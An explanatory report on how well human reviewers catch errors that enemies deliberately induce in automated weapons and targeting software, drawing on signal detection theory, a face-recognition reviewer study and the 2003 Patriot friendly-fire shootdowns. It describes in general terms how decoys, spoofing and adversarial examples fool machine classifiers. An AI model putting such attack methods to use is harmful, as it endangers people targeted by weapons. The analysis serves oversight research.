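# Whether human review catches deliberately induced errors by automated weapons

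## What does it mean to have a human review an automated weapon's targets?

An automated weapon uses software for some or all of the work of finding, identifying and attacking targets. The software may run the whole sequence, as some ships' guns do against incoming missiles, or only suggest what to attack. In human review, a person checks a target that the machine has proposed or is about to engage, and can stop the attack. Armed forces point to this check when critics ask what happens if the machine picks the wrong target. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", a statement quoted at the start of *Beyond Targeting*, a study of military decision software (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026).

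An enemy who knows about an automated weapon can try to make it err. Whether the human reviewer notices the error depends a good deal on the stage at which they review the targets and what they see on the screen.

### One engagement, step by step

In a battery of anti-aircraft missiles guarding an airfield, for example, the radar sends out pulses and picks up echoes. Software joins repeated echoes into a track, a moving point with a position, height and speed. The software then classifies the track as a type of object. It may compare the track's speed and path with stored profiles, and it may use identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which aircraft answer a coded radio query. If the software classifies the track as a hostile missile, it nominates the track, meaning that it presents the object to the crew as a target, typically as a symbol on a display with a few figures beside it.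 An operator approves or refuses the target. If the operator approves, the launcher fires, and guidance software steers the battery's missile to the object.

People can intervene at several points. Before launch, a commander decides whether to switch the weapon on, where, and what it may treat as hostile. While the software is tracking and classifying, a crew member can question a label. Most people who speak of human review mean review at nomination, when the software proposes a target. After launch, people have less chance to intervene, and with some weapons they have none. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons, covers missiles that lock on to a target with their own seeker only after launch. The operator chooses the target beforehand and relies on procedure to make it likely that nothing else is in view when the seeker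 switches on, but if a decoy is in view at that moment, no one reviews it.

The crew also reviews a nominated target only after software has chosen which echoes to keep, combined them and labeled the result. Unless the crew has another source of information, it can judge only that labeled result.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop if the weapon fires only if that person approves, and on the loop if the weapon fires unless that person stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches "in the loop" to the directive's category of "semi-autonomous" weapons and "on the loop" to its category of autonomous weapons under human supervision. Weapons that select and engage targets with no further human intervention are "out of the loop".

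An operator may fail to act because of doubt, distraction or overload. The weapon then holds its fire if the person is in the loop, but fires if the person is on the loop.

A human "in the loop" may also approve targets as a group rather than one by one. The Department of Defense allows the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. One approval can therefore cover a dozen vehicles, including any mock-up parked among them.

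US policy calls for weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not by itself require a person to check each target. The Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that people can exercise this judgment in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A draft law that a Senate committee finished in June 2026 would be more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that it would require that operators can supervise a system and intervene or end an engagement, and that the system keep records of how it selected its targets. A system could meet all of these requirements even if its crew looked at very few targets.

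### Weapons that act in seconds, and lists for later strikes

Human review covers two quite different kinds of system, one of which is the air-defense weapon. The U.S. Navy describes its Phalanx gun as an inner layer of defense against missiles and aircraft that have got past a fleet's other defenses, and says the gun performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. A 2026 paper by the advocacy group ARI, which urges Congress to regulate such weapons, lists Phalanx with two larger systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot (which has both automatic and manual modes), as weapons that can under defined conditions engage without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. These engagements can be over in seconds. The Department of Defense exempts supervised, or "on-the-loop", autonomous weapons from its special senior-level review when they defend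 staffed bases or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided the weapons select and engage only materiel, such as incoming missiles, and not people. The exemption therefore applies where the supervisor has the least time to intervene.

The other kind, the decision-support system, sorts information and proposes targets for strikes that other people will carry out later. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes targeting as a cycle in which staff at different levels identify, analyze, track, vet and approve targets, and software may assist at any step. It also notes that air defenses have used older, rule-based decision support for decades, so the two kinds of system overlap somewhat.

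In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case of how the newer systems are meant to work. The software combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and civilians' social media posts about troop movements. It gives analysts a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the software pairs available aircraft or launchers with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only aircraft or launchers already in position, and the software offers a munition with a larger blast and a revised estimate of harm. A commander and a military lawyer weigh the added risk against letting the target escape. Defense One (2026) describes a fuller process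 for planned strikes, in which one staff directorate turns the target database into a war plan and another turns the plan into orders for air units.

That gives several people hours or days to catch a false entry, which is a better position than the Phalanx crew's. But they may all be reading the same entry, and if nobody goes back to the underlying pictures or intercepts, their approvals amount to a single check. The number of targets also makes careful review harder. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that Maven Smart System, the main American decision-support system, helped a 20-person team do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes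 a way for users to validate the labels Maven's AI attaches to objects, but the existence of that function is little evidence of how closely anyone looks.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that the directive does not cover decision-support systems, because it applies to weapon systems and these only advise. Defense One reports that defense policy still requires humans to select every target.

### What an enemy can do to the machine

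An adversarially induced error is a machine error that an opponent caused on purpose. Accidents and faults don't count, however harmful they are. When a US strike hit a girls' school in Iran in 2026, the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door and that a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016, according to Defense One. Those findings suggest an outdated record rather than deliberate deception. The distinction matters for human review because an opponent can choose when to act and which sensor to attack, see what gets through, and do it again. The Department of Defense calls both kinds of error "failure", listing jamming, spoofing and decoys alongside coding errors and human mistakes, but it also asks for tests against adversaries who adapt.

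A false target is anything the machine nominates that nobody should attack. It may be a decoy, a civilian object, a friendly aircraft or a signal with nothing behind it. Opponents have three main ways of producing one:

- A decoy is an object made to resemble a target, such as an inflatable tank in a field. The camera records accurately what is there, and the mistake lies in taking it for a tank.
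- Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it takes for a real one. A transmitter might send a radar delayed copies of its own pulses, so that an aircraft appears on the display in an empty sky.
- An adversarial example is an input altered so that a trained model misclassifies it. In the best-known case, researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a special pattern on it, and an image-recognition program classified it as a rifle.

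*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, explains how an attacker can make a recognition model misidentify an image. The attacker calculates which small changes to the image would most increase the model's error, then makes them. The attacker does not need the enemy's own model, because changes worked out on a substitute often fool the original too. The RAND team trained a simple classifier on a public collection of small pictures, and it identified 73% of unaltered images correctly. An attacker with full knowledge of the model reduced that to 8%, and one who knew neither the training data nor the design reduced it to 18%.

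Those attacks altered image files directly, on a toy problem. In the field, an opponent has to paint or print the pattern on a real object, and it may not work when seen from the air. Zhang and colleagues conclude that cheaper, more ordinary tricks are often more effective. They studied hiding objects, so their conclusion may not hold for false targets. If it does, a wartime reviewer is more likely to face a decoy such as an inflatable tank than an object covered in an adversarial pattern.

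MIT Technology Review wrote that attackers might trick military software into "seeing things that aren't there" or missing things that are. The machine could then nominate a false target or fail to nominate a real one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022) gives an example of the second error, in which a machine mistakes an enemy jet for a bird.

Human review as defined here can help only with false detections, not missed targets. In the RAND study's scenario, one side searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals. Software combines the three, and people confirm the positive detections. If the enemy hides the asset well enough, the software detects nothing and the reviewers have nothing to confirm. If the enemy puts out decoys, the reviewers get all of them, and Zhang and colleagues observe that enough false alarms would swamp the staff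 until they had to ignore the system. Decoys can therefore be effective even when reviewers correctly reject them. The team tested only the hiding of targets and left decoys for later research, so the study has no figures on the errors a reviewer could catch.

### The argument that people are the remedy

David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for human review as a defense against deception in *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (2020), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The article argues that adversarial examples are more likely in war than in everyday life, because the enemy has the time and ability to construct them and controls the areas where armies most want to send machines. In everyday life, one might hope that they will be rare because they take care to construct. Even the tape that makes a driverless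 car misread a stop sign has to go in the right place.

But these attacks exploit peculiarities of the machine that people do not share, so people do not mistake the turtle for a rifle. Danks acknowledges complexities but holds that "human performance is strongly robust to adversarial attacks against AIs". He therefore recommends keeping humans in or on the loop so that they can recognize an attack and correct the system.

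The strongest argument for human review is that people and machines go wrong on different inputs. This can hold even if the machine is usually faster and more accurate at recognizing targets. An attacker who has tuned a pattern to fool a neural network has not tuned it to fool the person looking at the photograph, and a false target has to get past both. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different types of sensor for much the same reason. The argument is a good reason to include a person, and it has had some influence. Alhajjar, writing for NATO's air power center and citing Danks, calls humans in or on the loop "essential" and states that people working with AI can recognize an adversarial attack, although Danks had written only that they "can (hopefully!)" do so.

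Human review works only if the reviewer sees the evidence, isn't fooled by it, has time to examine it, and is willing and able to stop the attack.

A person who laughs at a turtle mislabeled as a rifle can see the picture, but an operator who sees only a symbol marked "rifle" has no more information than the machine. Danks concedes much of this for intelligence and surveillance systems, which handle more data than people can look through. Some sensors do the first sorting themselves and may not keep the original image, leaving nothing to inspect later. Danks thinks requiring systems to show their evidence would narrow the choice of models and arguably limit their performance.

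A human reviewer would plausibly not be fooled by the turtle. It is much less clear that a reviewer would recognize an inflatable tank as fake, since armies built decoys to deceive human observers long before image classifiers existed. Experiments are needed to show whether people resist even the newer attacks. Danks's examples are all of the kind where human and machine perception differ most.

Danks admits that time is another limit, since people might be unable to look at the evidence even if they had it. The problem is clearest in air defense, but it also affects decision support. Manson told GZERO Media that commanders still make the final decision, but that the ability to cross-check what it is based on is eroding.

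Danks says least about the reviewer's willingness and ability to stop the attack. Stopping it requires a reviewer who will believe their own reading over the machine's label and who has the authority to refuse and a control that works. The article also treats "in the loop" and "on the loop" as interchangeable, though being on the loop is harder because the operator has to notice the error and act before the weapon fires. ARI contends that on-the-loop oversight becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. Nadibaidze and colleagues more cautiously describe a risk that, in certain situations, people will not think critically enough about the software's output.

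## How good must a human check be to stop deliberately caused errors?

A reviewer can let some false targets through and still be worth having. For a weapon to attack a false target, the machine must nominate it and the reviewer must then approve it (or, if the reviewer is on the loop, fail to stop the attack in time). The chance of a wrongful attack is therefore a product:

P(attack on a false target) = P(machine nominates it) × P(reviewer approves it, given that the machine nominated it)

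If a machine nominates half the decoys in its view and the reviewer approves a fifth of those, one decoy in ten draws an attack. An opponent who sets out fifty decoys can expect five attacks.

The condition in the second term can be dropped only if the machine's errors and people's errors are unrelated. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separately measured error rates. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this calculation for laboratory safety, with an AI backing up a person. If the person spots 80% of hazards and the AI spots 70%, Radpour puts the chance that both miss one at 6%, which is 20% of 30%, but warns that correlated errors are the most dangerous case. The two accuracy figures alone are consistent with any joint failure rate from 0%, where the AI catches everything the person misses, to 20%, where it catches none of it.

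### When the person and the machine judge the same evidence

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, examined how well a second check works when some cases are hard for both checkers. Their example was software that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays for a human reader. Even if the software and the reader examine an X-ray separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their error rates plus a covariance, which is positive when cases that are hard for the software tend to be hard for the reader too.

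An illustrative example shows how large the extra term can be. Four-fifths of the cancers are easy to see and one-fifth are difficult. The software misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. When the software has missed a cancer, the reader also misses it in 18% of easy cases and 90% of difficult ones. Overall, the software misses about 14% of cancers and the reader misses 23.5%. Multiplying those rates gives 3% of cancers missed by both, while calculating the two groups separately gives more than 8%. The same equations describe false alarms, which correspond to false targets.

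The result also depends on how many of the cases are difficult. When Strigini and colleagues cut the share of difficult cases from 20% to 10%, the reader's error rate fell from 23.5% to 18.9%, although neither the reader nor the software had improved. An enemy can raise that share instead. If every case were difficult, the reader and the software would both fail 37% of the time. A catch rate from an exercise with ordinary machine errors is therefore a poor guide to performance against an enemy who picks the cases.

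*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), a paper on designing models to work with people, assumes that errors are independent in easy cases, where human mistakes are mostly random slips. The assumption seems reasonable for those cases, but an opponent trying to cause errors has little reason to present them.

Correlated errors also appear in data on human and AI decisions. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and hotel reviews. For cases where one person and an AI disagreed, they checked how a second person had judged the same case without AI help. The second person chose the AI's answer 71% of the time when it was right, but avoided it only 47% of the time when it was wrong, which is no better than chance. Deference can't explain the gap, because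 the second person never saw the AI's answer. The cases that misled the AI also tended to mislead people. The datasets did not cover targeting, and no opponent was choosing cases to exploit the AI. Such an opponent might have made the overlap larger or smaller.

Human reviewers could catch some deliberately caused errors easily because some attacks exploit quirks that people lack, like the patterned turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on software security, proposes a ratio for testing whether a checker shares the maker's blind spots. The tester divides the checker's miss rate on the maker's own errors by its miss rate on errors that someone planted independently. A ratio of 1 means independence, and anything higher means shared blind spots. For a weapon, testers could show reviewers one set of decoys that had deceived the classifier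 and another set chosen without reference to it. If reviewers approved 50% of the first set and 20% of the second, the ratio would be 2.5. If the first set contained only decoys like the turtle, the ratio would presumably be close to zero.

A reviewer who shares evidence with the machine can also give its agreement too much weight. Suppose a track's speed and path make "missile" four times as likely as "aircraft", and the software computes its label from them. An operator who counts the track and the label as two separate clues gets odds of 16 to 1, when the evidence supports only 4 to 1. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake. If the person and the machine are equally well informed, the right weight for each is 1/(1+λ), where λ is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. With complete overlap,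 each gets half weight, so the evidence counts once. In the model, a person who ignores the overlap when it is high can become less accurate as the machine gets more capable, because there is more evidence to count twice.

### Catching false targets without refusing real ones

The catch rate is the share of nominated false targets that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects every nomination has a catch rate of 100%, so the catch rate should be read alongside the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct nominations that the reviewer rejects.

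Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of detecting errors and apply signal detection theory to it. The theory separates how well a person can tell two things apart (sensitivity, written d′) from how readily the person gives one answer rather than the other (bias, measured by the criterion c). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check other models' work, describes d′ as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and c as where the overseer draws the line between them. For a target reviewer the formulas are:

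d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = ½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the center of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who catches 84% of false targets and refuses 16% of real ones therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer does no better than guessing. A positive c means the reviewer leans toward refusal, but the sign is reversed in papers where a "hit" means rejecting an error.

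Ordering reviewers to be more careful shifts their decision threshold (c), so they catch more errors but also make more false rejections. Raising their sensitivity (d′) requires a change such as a sharper picture, better training or a second source. Machine advice can also shift c alone. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) studied 290 people solving word puzzles and found that AI recommendations made them readier to say yes but did not significantly change d′.

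### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. In each row the machine makes 1,000 nominations.

| Situation | False targets | Catch rate | False rejection rate | False targets attacked | Real targets refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine errors | 20 | 80% | 5% | 4 | 49 |
| Deception, reviewer equally willing to refuse real targets | 200 | 50% | 5% | 100 | 40 |
| Deception, stricter reviewer | 200 | 80% | 21% | 40 | about 170 |
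| Deception, reviewer strict enough to let only 4 through | 200 | 98% | 66% | 4 | about 530 |

In the first row, the machine makes occasional mistakes and the reviewer catches most of them. In the second, an opponent has supplied 200 false targets chosen to look plausible, and wrongful attacks rise from 4 to 100. The larger number of false targets multiplies wrongful attacks by 10, and the lower catch rate multiplies them by another 2.5.

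The reviewer's d′ has dropped from about 2.5 to 1.6 because the false targets now look more like real ones. The last two rows keep d′ at 1.6 and change only how strict the reviewer is. The reviewer would have to refuse a fifth of the real targets to catch 80% of the false ones again. Bringing wrongful attacks back down to 4 would require refusing two-thirds of the real targets. To catch 98% of false targets while refusing only 5% of real ones, the reviewer would need a d′ of 3.7.

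Whether these results are acceptable depends on how bad each kind of error is. With ordinary errors, the reviewer prevents 16 wrongful attacks and refuses 49 real targets, so review is worthwhile only if a wrongful attack is at least three times as bad as a lost target. In the second row, the reviewer prevents 100 wrongful attacks and refuses 40 real targets. A mediocre check can therefore be worth more under deception than a good check is against ordinary errors, even though it lets far more wrongful attacks through.

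The consequences of wrongly refusing or approving a strike vary a lot. A ship's crew that refuses to fire at a real incoming missile may not get another chance, whereas analysts who refuse an entry on a list for later strikes can usually look again. Wrongly approving a strike wastes a munition if the target is an inflatable tank, but kills the crew if it is a friendly aircraft.

### What 801 people made of four algorithms' mistakes

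Few studies measure how often people catch targeting errors, but face recognition has a similar arrangement. An algorithm classifies two photographs as showing the same person, and a human reviewer accepts or rejects the match. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch the false matches of four commercial algorithms. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored the research.

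A face recognition algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. The team ran nearly nine million comparisons and found, for each algorithm, the thresholds at which it would wrongly match one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of different people. These four thresholds mark off three bands, for loose, medium and strict security settings. For each algorithm, the team took three pairs of different people from each band, almost always the three with the highest scores, and added three pairs showing the same person.

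Each of the 801 untrained reviewers saw the 12 pairs from one algorithm in random order and rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. The main analysis counted "not sure" as a refusal.

Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest setting and 21% at the strictest, so the catch rate fell from 91.5% to 79%. The rate of wrong acceptances therefore more than doubled, though the paper's discussion mistakenly states that detection rates fell by more than half. Sensitivity was 1.81 at the loosest setting, 1.70 at the medium one and 1.24 at the strictest. Reviewers also rejected 33% of the genuine matches. At that rate, they would reject 264 of the 800 real targets in the worked example.

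The criterion c also fell, from 0.46 to 0.18, but this follows arithmetically from the drop in the catch rate, because all three calculations use the same genuine pairs. The team interprets the fall as reviewers becoming less inclined to answer "different people", which seems doubtful because the reviewers did not know which band a pair came from.

The most likely explanation for the main result is that a strict algorithm has already rejected the pairs that look different, leaving near-doubles that are hard for people as well. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) had predicted that false matches at secure settings would be rare and much harder for people to detect. In an earlier study, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked students to find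 a passport applicant among eight faces that an algorithm had picked as most similar. The students got more than half of the adult cases wrong, which hinted at the same effect, though some of the difficulty came from photographs taken years apart.

Reviewers' d′ also varied by algorithm. At the strictest setting, it ranged from 1.06 to 1.44, although the algorithms were about equally accurate by themselves. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms may use more of the same features that people do. If so, a buyer who needs human review should compare how each product's mistakes look to a person as well as how many it makes. The evidence is thin because each algorithm contributed only three false pairs per band, so one pair of unusually close lookalikes could shift its score.

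When nobody is trying to cause errors, a strict setting still leaves fewer of them overall. A million random comparisons would produce about 900 false matches in the loosest band and 9 in the strictest. At the reviewers' measured error rates, about 77 and 2 of these would get past review. These figures don't apply to an impostor who looks for a double, or to a decoy that an opponent has refined until it passes, because neither is a random comparison. A strict setting makes such a deception harder to find. But once the opponent has found one, the first term in the formula is close to 1, and the target's protection depends on how often reviewers catch the kind of error that people catch least.

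The study had no adversary, so it shows only that a machine's rarer errors are harder for people, not how well people catch deliberate ones. Several of its conditions probably favored the reviewers. They had no time limit, and the photographs were uniformly good. Three-quarters of the pairs were false, which may have encouraged refusals. In actual use, false matches would be rare and attention might slip. The reviewers also did not see the algorithm's verdict, and Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people who did see one often failed to correct its errors. People are also unusually good at judging faces and have no comparable skill with radar tracks.

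The reviewers were also untrained, and the team deliberately gave them the hardest pairs in each band to approximate the worst that reviewers would do. White and colleagues found that specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better than students. Ordinary passport officers, who used the same kind of software in their daily work, did no better than the students, so practice alone seems to help little.

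### Targets that never reach the reviewer

A catch rate covers only the targets the machine nominated. In the worked example, the list stayed at 1,000 entries while the false targets rose from 20 to 200, so the real targets fell from 980 to 800. If the list has a fixed length, the extra decoys displaced 180 real targets, and a reviewer could not recover them even by rejecting every decoy.

The machine can also leave out alternatives. Software might rate a track as 55% likely to be a bomber and 45% likely to be an airliner, then display only "bomber". The reviewer can still refuse, but cannot see that the call was close. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes this in *The Triage Trap* from automation bias, in which a person follows the machine despite available evidence that it is wrong. Training in skepticism may help with automation bias, because the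 operator can see the other options but gives them too little weight, but it cannot show an operator which option the software dropped.

Opponents can cause errors deliberately. In a training exercise that Talbert describes, software was watching a hotel's cameras when a role-player left by a side exit, head lowered and simply disguised. The software ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. No analyst found the person until another sensor suggested that they had left the building. An analyst then rewound the footage and noticed their uneven walk. Talbert also cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which one side struck decoy artillery while the real threats moved freely, and lost about half its force. The details are sparse, and Talbert offers both cases as illustrations rather than proof.

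The analyst in the hotel exercise succeeded because the raw footage still existed and something outside the ranking gave the analyst a reason to look at it. To measure how many targets a system leaves out, testers have to show it real targets and count those that never appear on its list. A log of reviewers' decisions can't provide that count because it covers only the items the system nominated.

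## Why did Patriot crews fail to stop two friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defense missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard. On March 22 a battery destroyed a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. On April 2 Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The errors came from a broken transponder, loose classification rules and radar interference, not from enemy deception. In both cases people could have stopped the attack.

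*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the campaign, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns. In *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding counts 3 out of 12 because he includes an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Patriot did not fire in that case, so 2 out of 11 is the better count of wrongful attacks.

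Neither figure gives a catch rate, because the public inquiries do not include the number of false targets that crews refused. But the system had many chances to produce false targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the nine enemy missiles with some 41,000 coalition flights, a ratio of more than 4,000 flights to each missile. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

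### An automatic mode built for nuclear war

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which the operator must approve each launch (in the loop), and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless the operator stops it (on the loop). The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking an engineer at the main contractor where the logic for Patriot's automatic mode had come from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, an American defense against nuclear missiles that operated briefly in the 1970s. Once someone authorized Safeguard to start, the computer mostly fought the battle by itself. Hawley considers that reasonable for a system meant to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, but Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is much more likely.

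The Safeguard logic also gave operators few "decision leverage points", Hawley's term for places where a person can influence an engagement in progress. An operator could let the sequence run or stop it, but had few ways to adjust it.

Studies done before Patriot entered service in 1984 had shown the Army that the system's logic was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. The Army initially instructed units not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, ballistic missiles gave crews too little time to direct each step, so units switched to automatic mode, and the Army was very pleased with the results.

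Those results were probably much worse than the Army believed. President George H. W. Bush said that Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Iraqi Scud missiles, but a congressional panel concluded in 1992 that it had downed no more than four of 47 (MIT Technology Review, *Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005). Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, yet confidence in automatic mode lasted until the 2003 shootdowns, Hawley wrote in a letter published in Armed Forces Journal (*Controlling armed robots*, 2011). In 2003 units again engaged ballistic missiles in what *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) calls a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode".

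### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the Tornado shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time. Ground staff had tested its IFF before the flight, and its crew checked the switches on the way back. As the pilot began descending toward the base, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet.

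The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had complied with the rules for self-defense, and US Central Command found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It is less clear which mode the battery was in. Hawley blames reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns, but the British summary describes the crew's decision to fire and does not name the mode. If that description is exact, a person in the loop approved the attack that killed the Tornado crew.

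Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have shown that the Tornado was friendly. Coalition aircraft used encrypted Mode 4 codes and unencrypted Mode 1 codes. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado did not answer, most likely because its IFF had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The British board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, which the board counted as a contributory factor. But a Mode 1 query might also have failed if the power loss had disabled the whole IFF unit.

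The missing IFF reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The software already used the lack of a reply to classify tracks as hostile, so an operator who took it as confirmation of that classification would have counted the same evidence twice. Friendly aircraft also often failed to reply. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

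The software also based the label on the Tornado's flight path. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending toward its base met those criteria. The British board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery and had no full picture of the airspace. The board thought they would have been more likely to recognize the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working if they had had a better picture. This battery was an extreme case of a wider problem. The Defense Science Board found that air-defense systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone".

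Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British board gives about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 report gives less than 10 seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says three minutes passed between the system's classification of the Tornado and the aircraft's destruction. The three minutes must include the interceptor's flight, so they may be compatible with the British figure, but 10 seconds is harder to reconcile with it. The British figure deserves more weight because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions the 10 seconds in passing.

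If the crew did have a minute, they could have waited. The board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew would have risked their lives by waiting, because a real anti-radiation missile would have kept flying toward them.

### The F/A-18 and the standby measure

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before the system fired. Units put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode and kept tracking and classifying targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In principle, this put a person back in the decision to fire.

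On April 2 two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the sequence from Central Command's summary. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to a command center, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, reported a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the unit the battery was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

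There was no missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at MIT, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals, and that the system had matched the resulting false targets to real aircraft. Ding likewise describes "ghost tracks" that appeared when neighboring Patriot radars followed the same plane. If that is what happened, the second battery's report added little, and the agreement of people at three posts was hardly better evidence than one person's opinion, because the same interference could have misled both batteries.

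According to Hawley, the tactical director, who was running the battle from the battalion's command post, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the system had already classified a track as hostile, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

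Two of the newer PAC-3 interceptors hit the jet. A PAC-3 turns on its own seeker as it nears its target, which it destroys by colliding with it. According to Hawley, the seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found the F/A-18, which was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time". Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit.

Central Command's version, as reported by the Washington Post, is instead that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the official summary gave no details. If the director meant to fire, human review took place and the reviewer approved a false target, whereas in Hawley's version nobody decided to fire. Hawley's version seems more likely, since his team read the inquiry documents and interviewed people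 familiar with the events. He also calls the order "tantamount to an order to engage", so a short official summary could easily have described it as an order to launch.

According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), the standby measure failed because the command that returned a launcher to ready also removed the only thing stopping it from firing. Hawley writes that the Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly consent to an engagement.

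### Was it the director, the training or the software?

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, holding that there had been enough evidence at the time to end the engagement after launch. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, but the director first had to realize that a launcher had fired, and then conclude, before the missile arrived, that two batteries and the command post were all wrong. Hawley calls the board's view hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action. The board may have been right that the evidence existed, but that does not mean a person in the director's position was likely to act on it.

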